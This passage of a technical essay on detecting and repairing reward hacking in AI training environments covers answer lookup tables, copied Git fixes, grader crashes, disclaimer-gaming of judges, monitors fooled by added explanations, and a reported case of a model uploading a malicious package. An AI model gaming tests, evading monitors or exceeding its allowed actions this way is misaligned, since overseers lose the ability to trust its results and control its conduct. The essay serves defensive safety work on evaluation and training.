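A similar thing happened with a more elaborate hack, in an environment where agents had to write a C compiler. The sandbox contained the test programs and an existing compiler, `gcc`, which the task needed for other purposes. An agent could run `gcc` on the test programs, store the results in a table, and submit a "compiler" that looked up the answers. The environment already defended against this by grading each submission again on altered copies of the programs, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing.

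One agent built a table of stored answers that ignored differences in names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best score without cheating was 289. The developers then made deeper changes, such as writing constants differently and adding redundant parentheses, and the table failed on 98.6 percent of the programs. A future agent could presumably learn to ignore those changes too. Generating new test programs for every build fixes the problem completely, because no stored table can contain their answers.

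*Avalon-M1* concludes that a repair should restore the property the task depends on. In the compiler task, the submission must be able to handle programs it has never seen, and in a repository task, the agent must be unable to reach any copy of the fix. Blocking one command or website closes only one route, so the team needs a rule that covers all of them.

Even then, the model may have memorized the fix in earlier training. In a cricket-betting environment, Avalon's bets won 61.8 percent of the time, compared with the 57.5 percent expected from accurate market odds, which suggests that the model had memorized some of the results. Changing the sandbox cannot remove memorized answers, so for repository tasks the team would need bugs that are newer than the model's training data or that the team creates itself.

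### Why one search ended and another did not

In Xiaomi's search, the hack agent eventually found no more hacks. However, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that patching and loophole-finding do not converge. Each patch pushed the search toward subtler loopholes, and this cycle continued for as long as the model was under pressure to earn reward.

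The SocioHack benchmark consists of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two come from real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. The researchers removed these historical patches and trained a Qwen model to score well under the original rules. Without being asked to look for loopholes, the model developed strategies that matched 61 percent of the patches.

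In each round, the policy reads the rules, the scoring criteria and a list of patches, then writes a plan. A second language model turns the plan into actions and calculates the result. When a plan succeeds by using a loophole, the system writes a patch in ordinary language and adds it to the list. A plan that violates a patch receives no reward. A permitted plan receives a base reward of 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 depending on its rank in the group.

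This design strongly encourages the policy to keep searching, because the policy always earns extra reward for beating the best score. The patches also don't change the simulation, which stays frozen throughout training, so an exploit would still produce the same high score if the filter failed to recognize it. In the terms used for coding agents, a SocioHack patch is closer to zeroing a flagged episode than to repairing the environment. Larger penalties and limits on how far the model could change slowed its exploration but didn't suppress it.

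Xiaomi's team could change the environment itself. The hack in a repository task depends on finding the published fix, so deleting the last copy makes that hack impossible, however the agent words its request. A regulation has no equivalent item to delete, because its loopholes are gaps between its wording and its drafters' intent, and ordinary language can leave many of them. Liu and colleagues found that patches written by language models often closed a shallow exploit but left the underlying mechanism in place.

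The searches also stopped for different reasons. Xiaomi's ended, and training began, once a separate agent failed to find an exploit. In SocioHack, the searcher is the policy being trained, so it improves as the patches accumulate. SocioHack's result is a reasonable warning about tasks graded on open-ended criteria, such as essays, business plans or medical advice, although no finite run can prove that the cycle of exploits and patches would never end.

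The environments in *Avalon-M1* fall between these cases. Many had a definite secret to protect, but the developers were still making repairs while the policy was training, and some tasks needed internet access. Under those conditions, the policy switched to new ways of hacking for a time, even where a lasting repair was possible. A team that can finish its repairs before training and block network access should expect a result more like Xiaomi's.

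### What a search that finds nothing can show

An empty search depends on how many attempts the searcher made and on what it was able to do. If it would find a particular exploit with probability p on each attempt, the chance of missing it in n independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an exploit works on 1 percent of attempts (p = 0.01), 100 attempts would all fail 37 percent of the time, and 300 would all fail about 5 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, after n failed attempts a team can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3/n. After 50 failed attempts, p could still be as high as about 6 percent.

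A training run makes far more attempts than most searches for hacks do. Suppose one build script leaves the same obscure leak in many environments, and an agent finds it once in 5,000 attempts. A hack agent that makes 1,000 attempts in those environments has an 82 percent chance of missing it. If the same environments supply 5,000 of the 25,000 attempts in each training step, the policy should find the leak about once per step, even before training reinforces it. On a hard task, that first success gets a large advantage, so the policy will soon use the leak more often.

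More attempts don't help if the exploit is beyond the searcher's ability, because p is then zero for the searcher but may not be for the policy. In the compiler table example, a searcher whose only method was to store the original programs would have reported that the altered copies defeated the hack, but a stronger agent found that it could ignore the alterations.

The policy's ability also changes during training. The larger model in *MiMo-V2.6* rose from 58.4 to 72.6 percent on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. A hack agent built on the model as it was before that training might miss exploits that the improved policy can carry out. The examples given to a hack agent can also narrow its search. An agent that has mostly seen leaks in caches will probably focus on caches and pay less attention to the grader or the wording of the feedback.

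A team can measure part of this weakness by putting known leaks back into a sample of environments and counting how many the hack agent finds. If it finds 45 of 50, it probably misses about a tenth of leaks of that kind, and a search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that an environment has none than it would be from an agent that found 20. The test gives little information about kinds of exploit that nobody thought to plant. To look for those, the team could run the search with a stronger model than the one it is training, and repeat it during training with recent checkpoints of the policy, which may have learned exploits that the original hack agent could not have found.

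## Choosing a response and checking that it worked

A team should usually try repairing the environment before relying on filters or penalties, because repair also works on hacks that a monitor would miss. Whether to make an exception depends on how precisely the team can describe the flaw, how well it can detect the hack, and how much honest practice the model would lose.

A slow repair is rarely a good reason to leave a leaky environment in training. The team can remove it the same day, train on the others, and restore it once it is fixed. If 200 of 10,000 environments leak, the run loses 2 percent of its tasks until they are repaired. If those tasks are the only ones that teach some skill, the team can keep using them during the repair by discarding hacked episodes or giving them zero reward.

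### From the flaw to a response

The team should start by trying to state the flaw as something a program could check. "The agent can reach a copy of the fix" is precise enough, but "The judge rewards bad essays" is too vague for developers to know what to change or when they have finished.

Even if the flaw is too vague to state, a stricter verifier may exist. Using it as the training reward is a form of repair, and the main obstacle is usually the time it takes to run. If attempts last 15 minutes, as Du and colleagues' did on average, and half of them pass, a six-minute check on every pass would add about 20 percent to the average time. Checking one pass in ten would add only 2 percent and would be enough to measure how common the hacks are, but most hacks would still be rewarded.

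A team that can't repair the environment and has no practical verifier has to rely on its monitor. The team then needs to know how often honest attempts succeed, because setting the reward for detected hacks to zero discourages a hack only if the monitor catches it more often than honest attempts fail.

A team also needs to know whether the monitor's mistakes follow a pattern that the model could learn. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, 5 percent of hacks in runs without a monitor had an explanation after the code. In runs where a judge applied penalties, 29 percent did, and hacks with such explanations were slightly more likely to escape the judge. Before training, a team can look for weaknesses like this by rewriting known hacks in several ways, such as adding explanations or removing comments, and checking whether the monitor's verdict changes.

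| What the team finds | Suggested response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An exact flaw, and a repair that honest solutions survive | Repair, then keep counting attempts at the hack | Undetected hacks lose their reward too |
| A vague flaw, but an affordable stricter verifier | Use the stricter verifier as the reward | The team doesn't have to list every hack |
| A task that no honest attempt can pass | Remove it until someone fixes it | A single missed hack gets all the positive credit |
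| No repair yet, an accurate rule for spotting the hack, and frequent honest passes | Zero the flagged passes | Hacking earns less than honest work |
| No repair yet, and a monitor that is a probe or flags much honest work | Discard flagged episodes, including failed hacks | False flags cost practice but don't discourage honest work |
| No repair yet, a weak monitor and few honest passes | Remove the environment | Neither zeroing nor discarding is likely to stop the hack |

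These recommendations rest partly on judgment, since none of the experiments discussed here compares all the responses in one setting. The table leaves out penalties that score a hack below an ordinary failure, because they do the most damage when the monitor is wrong. These penalties make more sense when detection is nearly certain, as in the number puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues used.

Repairing the environment often has to be combined with the other responses. If the training system collects episodes in advance, some from the leaky version may still be queued when the environment is repaired. The team should discard those groups entirely or rerun every attempt in them, because mixing old and new attempts in one group would compare agents that could reach the leaked fix with agents that couldn't. Zeroing can also handle hacks that get past the repair, if a simple rule can identify them.

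### A fix left in the Git history

Suppose an agent has been copying fixes from later commits in 300 repository tasks. Repairing the environment is the best response, because the flaw is well defined and neither a stricter verifier nor a monitor can reliably distinguish copied fixes from ones the agent wrote itself.

The team should take the 300 tasks out of training and delete everything later than the starting commit. It should restrict network access in the same change, so that agents don't download the fix instead. The tasks can return once the official fix passes in a clean sandbox. If an agent still obtains the fix online, the network log will probably show it, and the team can give that passing attempt a reward of zero.

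The team may also want to tell the agent not to look for a published fix. Anthropic advises outside evaluators to phrase such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). In its July incidents, the prompts falsely said Claude had no internet access, which may have led Claude to question whether the systems it reached were real.

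The team should add the instruction against copying at the same time as it repairs the leak. If it forbids copying while the leak is still open, training also rewards the model for disobeying whenever a copied fix earns a reward.

### A judge that rewards disclaimers

Anthropic's model gamed an honesty reward by adding caveats. The flaw that allowed this is harder to describe than a leak because some caveats are useful. An answer that admits real uncertainty should score higher than a confident guess.

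The best response is probably to turn off the honesty reward until the team has repaired the judge. The team can test each new version of the judge on pairs of answers that differ only in their caveats. Adding an empty caveat shouldn't raise the score, and deleting a caveat that the reader needs should lower it. A judge that passes only the first test may be penalizing all caveats.

Discarding works badly here because the habit can spread to almost every answer. Suppose a disclaimer adds 0.2 to the score of otherwise equal answers. If four of eight answers include one, those four get an advantage of +0.1 and the others get −0.1. Once all eight include a disclaimer, a good monitor would discard the whole group.

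Repairing the judge at that point wouldn't remove the habit either, because GRPO would have no plain answers to reinforce. If the habit is only a few days old, this is a reason to return to a checkpoint that still writes plain answers. Penalizing caveats directly would be quicker than a rollback, but the model could learn to leave out important warnings.

### A task with no honest solution

If hacks are the only attempts a task can reward, the team should remove it immediately. Anthropic has found that environments that reward cheating, or that models can't solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior.

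Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show how quickly a model can learn to hack on these tasks. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompt hinted at exploits such as ending the program before the tests ran. In runs where the model learned to hack, it did so in nearly every attempt by the end of training, which normally lasted 24 steps. Without the hints, hacking would probably take longer to emerge.

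It can be hard to tell an impossible task from a very difficult one, so doubtful tasks should stay out of training until someone has checked them. This will exclude some that are merely difficult, but under GRPO the model wouldn't learn from those until an honest attempt succeeded. The team can keep a few impossible tasks for testing, because any pass on them is evidence of a hack.

### A rare new exploit late in an expensive run

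Suppose the team notices, on day 36 of a 40-day run, that some agents crash the grader in a way that records a pass. The exploit appears in 30 of the 25,000 attempts in one training step, and nobody yet understands how it works.

The team should act before it has a full explanation. If the exploit's share doubled every ten steps, it would grow from 0.12 percent to about 31 percent in 80 steps. A sensible first response is to remove the environments where the exploit has appeared, continue training on the others, and discard any further episodes that a monitor flags.

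Discarding flagged attempts is the safer choice at this stage because most flags will be wrong. A monitor with 80 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate would flag 24 of the hacks along with about 250 honest attempts. Discarding everything flagged would remove about 1 percent of the step's attempts, whereas giving them zero reward would count some correct solutions as failures. Once someone finds the cause, the repair may be as simple as no longer counting a crash as a pass.

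Rolling back is hard to justify for such a rare exploit unless the model keeps attempting it after the repair or starts using similar tricks elsewhere. This judgment is based on the expense of rolling back, and it would change if the exploit involved attacks on real systems.

The forum post *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests concentrating work on robust environments at the end of training. In this example, the team could spend the last four days on the environments it trusts most. As a fallback, the post describes training the original base model to imitate the finished model on episodes without hacking. This could take much less compute than repeating reinforcement learning, but some of the tendency to hack might carry over, particularly because the two models share a base.

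### Making the tasks easier

A team can also make hacking less likely by training on easier tasks. In coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, this lowered the share of unmonitored runs that hacked from 100 to 60 percent. Even among runs that hacked, models trained on the easier tasks scored about 4 percentage points higher on the same test problems.

Easier tasks help most when the team can't yet detect the hack, because they don't require a monitor. But most runs on the easy set still ended in hacking, so easier tasks can't replace repairing the environment.

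The researchers suggest lowering the difficulty or using a curriculum, which introduces harder tasks gradually. Their experiments kept the same mix of tasks throughout each run, so they don't show whether hacking would start when harder tasks were introduced. A team that tries a curriculum should check for hacking after each increase in difficulty.

Partial credit was less useful. When the researchers rewarded solutions by the share of tests passed, about as much hacking had emerged by the end as with all-or-nothing rewards.

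### Permission to hack and rewards for reporting

If a team can't close a loophole, it can try to limit what else the model learns from using it. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it may use the hack, so that it doesn't learn hacking as a form of disobedience. They leave out the instruction when they deploy the model. When Jose and Stastny tried this with their faulty coding problems, the models still learned to hack, but on tests of broader misconduct, such as blackmail and framing a colleague, they scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

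Permission given in advance didn't have the same effect. Jose and Stastny trained other models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Those models gave favorable answers about hacking, but after learning to hack they behaved worse than hacking models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit, and note that the prompts can speed up hacking. Khalifa and colleagues found that the method nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction, but that it interfered with learning to solve the puzzles more than filtering or penalties did. Inoculation therefore seems best as a backup for loopholes that the team suspects but can't find or close.

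Rewarding the model for reporting hackable tasks could help developers repair them. Under the proposal discussed earlier, an accepted report would earn slightly more than a pass. The model could show that an exploit is real by submitting two nearly identical wrong answers, of which only the one using the exploit passes. If the exploit is copying a leaked fix, the copied answer is correct, so the model would instead have to show where it found the code. The proposal is untested, and rewarding models for finding exploits might also make them better at hacking.

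### Checking the result

Before changing anything, the team should save the affected model and run every check on it to get a baseline for the same checks after the fix.

At least one monitor should play no part in training, including in decisions about which episodes to discard. If the training monitor is a probe, a second probe on a different layer may be useful. Wong and colleagues penalized the model using a probe at layer 22 and found that training had changed the activations at layers 18 and 22 in ways that lowered the scores of the probes there. The scores of probes at layers 9, 27 and 35 showed no such drop.

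A monitor that reads the model's reasoning should also have evidence from outside that reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors on the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and found that they would have missed it because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Asking the model whether it did something wrong isn't reliable either. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models described their own attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time.

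Next, the team should rescore passing attempts from before and after the fix with a stricter verifier. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a system that asks GPT-5 several times whether a solution is a hack and takes a majority vote. Its developers manually checked hundreds of the hacks it detected. The system classified 30 percent of models' solutions on the coding benchmark GSO as hacks, including many that the benchmark's correctness tests had missed. A narrow majority shows that a person should review the case, but a wide one can still be wrong because the same model can make the same mistake every time.

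A successful repair should reduce the share of passes that the stricter verifier rejects without reducing the number it accepts. If both drop, the repair may have caused some honest solutions to fail.

One clean training run is weak evidence that a fix works. Wong and colleagues found that discarding hacked episodes with perfect labels failed in 40 percent of runs. At that failure rate, three runs would all stay clean about 22 percent of the time, and six would do so about 5 percent. A company can't repeat a large run six times, but it can train several short branches from one checkpoint with the data in different orders, though these may miss a hack that takes longer to emerge.

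The team also needs to search for exploits again after each repair. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) cautions that models may cheat more severely when developers block easier exploits.

Anthropic asks outside evaluators to have the model inspect the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape. The test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The same test would suit a repaired training environment.

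Finally, the team should test the model on tasks it wasn't trained on, some close to the training tasks and others very different. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, training in hackable coding environments raised a model's hacking rate on one set of impossible coding tasks from 3 to 38 percent. The rate rose only slightly on simple text tasks with exploitable grading, so a team that tested only on those would have missed most of the change.

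Longer tasks can reveal other shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on tasks that require a sequence of tool calls, where they could skip a verification step or tamper with functions used in grading.

The test prompts should vary too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment that certain contexts still trigger. A team that has used inoculation prompting should therefore test the model with prompts like those in training as well as ordinary ones.

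Even a broad set of tests can miss an important combination of circumstances. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope, but it has since added one.

### What a low hacking rate means

In late 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, and that Claude Fable 5.2 hacked 4.1 percent of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent). The high rates show that current models can find hacks in these scenarios, and the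 low rates show that a model can be capable without using them often.

An average can hide a problem confined to one scenario. If Gray Swan weights the 25 scenarios equally, a model that hacked 20 percent of the time in one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8 percent. A model that always hacked in one scenario and almost never in the others would score about 4 percent. A developer would need the results for each scenario to know whether to look for one specific flaw or a general tendency.

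Twenty-five scenarios also can't cover every kind of hack. If they were a random sample of the situations an agent meets and a model hacked in none of them, it could still hack in up to about 11 percent of situations, at 95 percent confidence.

Even a low hacking rate can also lead to frequent hacks over many tasks, which is why Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero. If an agent had 100 independent opportunities to hack each day, it would hack at least once on about 55 percent of days at a rate of 0.8 percent, and on more than 98 percent of days at a rate of 4.1 percent.

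The scores don't show why a model rarely hacks. Its developer might have repaired environments, penalized hacks or changed something else. If it penalized hacks, the model might still use some that Gray Swan's checks also miss. To find out whether a particular fix worked, the developer would have to run the benchmark on versions of the model trained with and without it.
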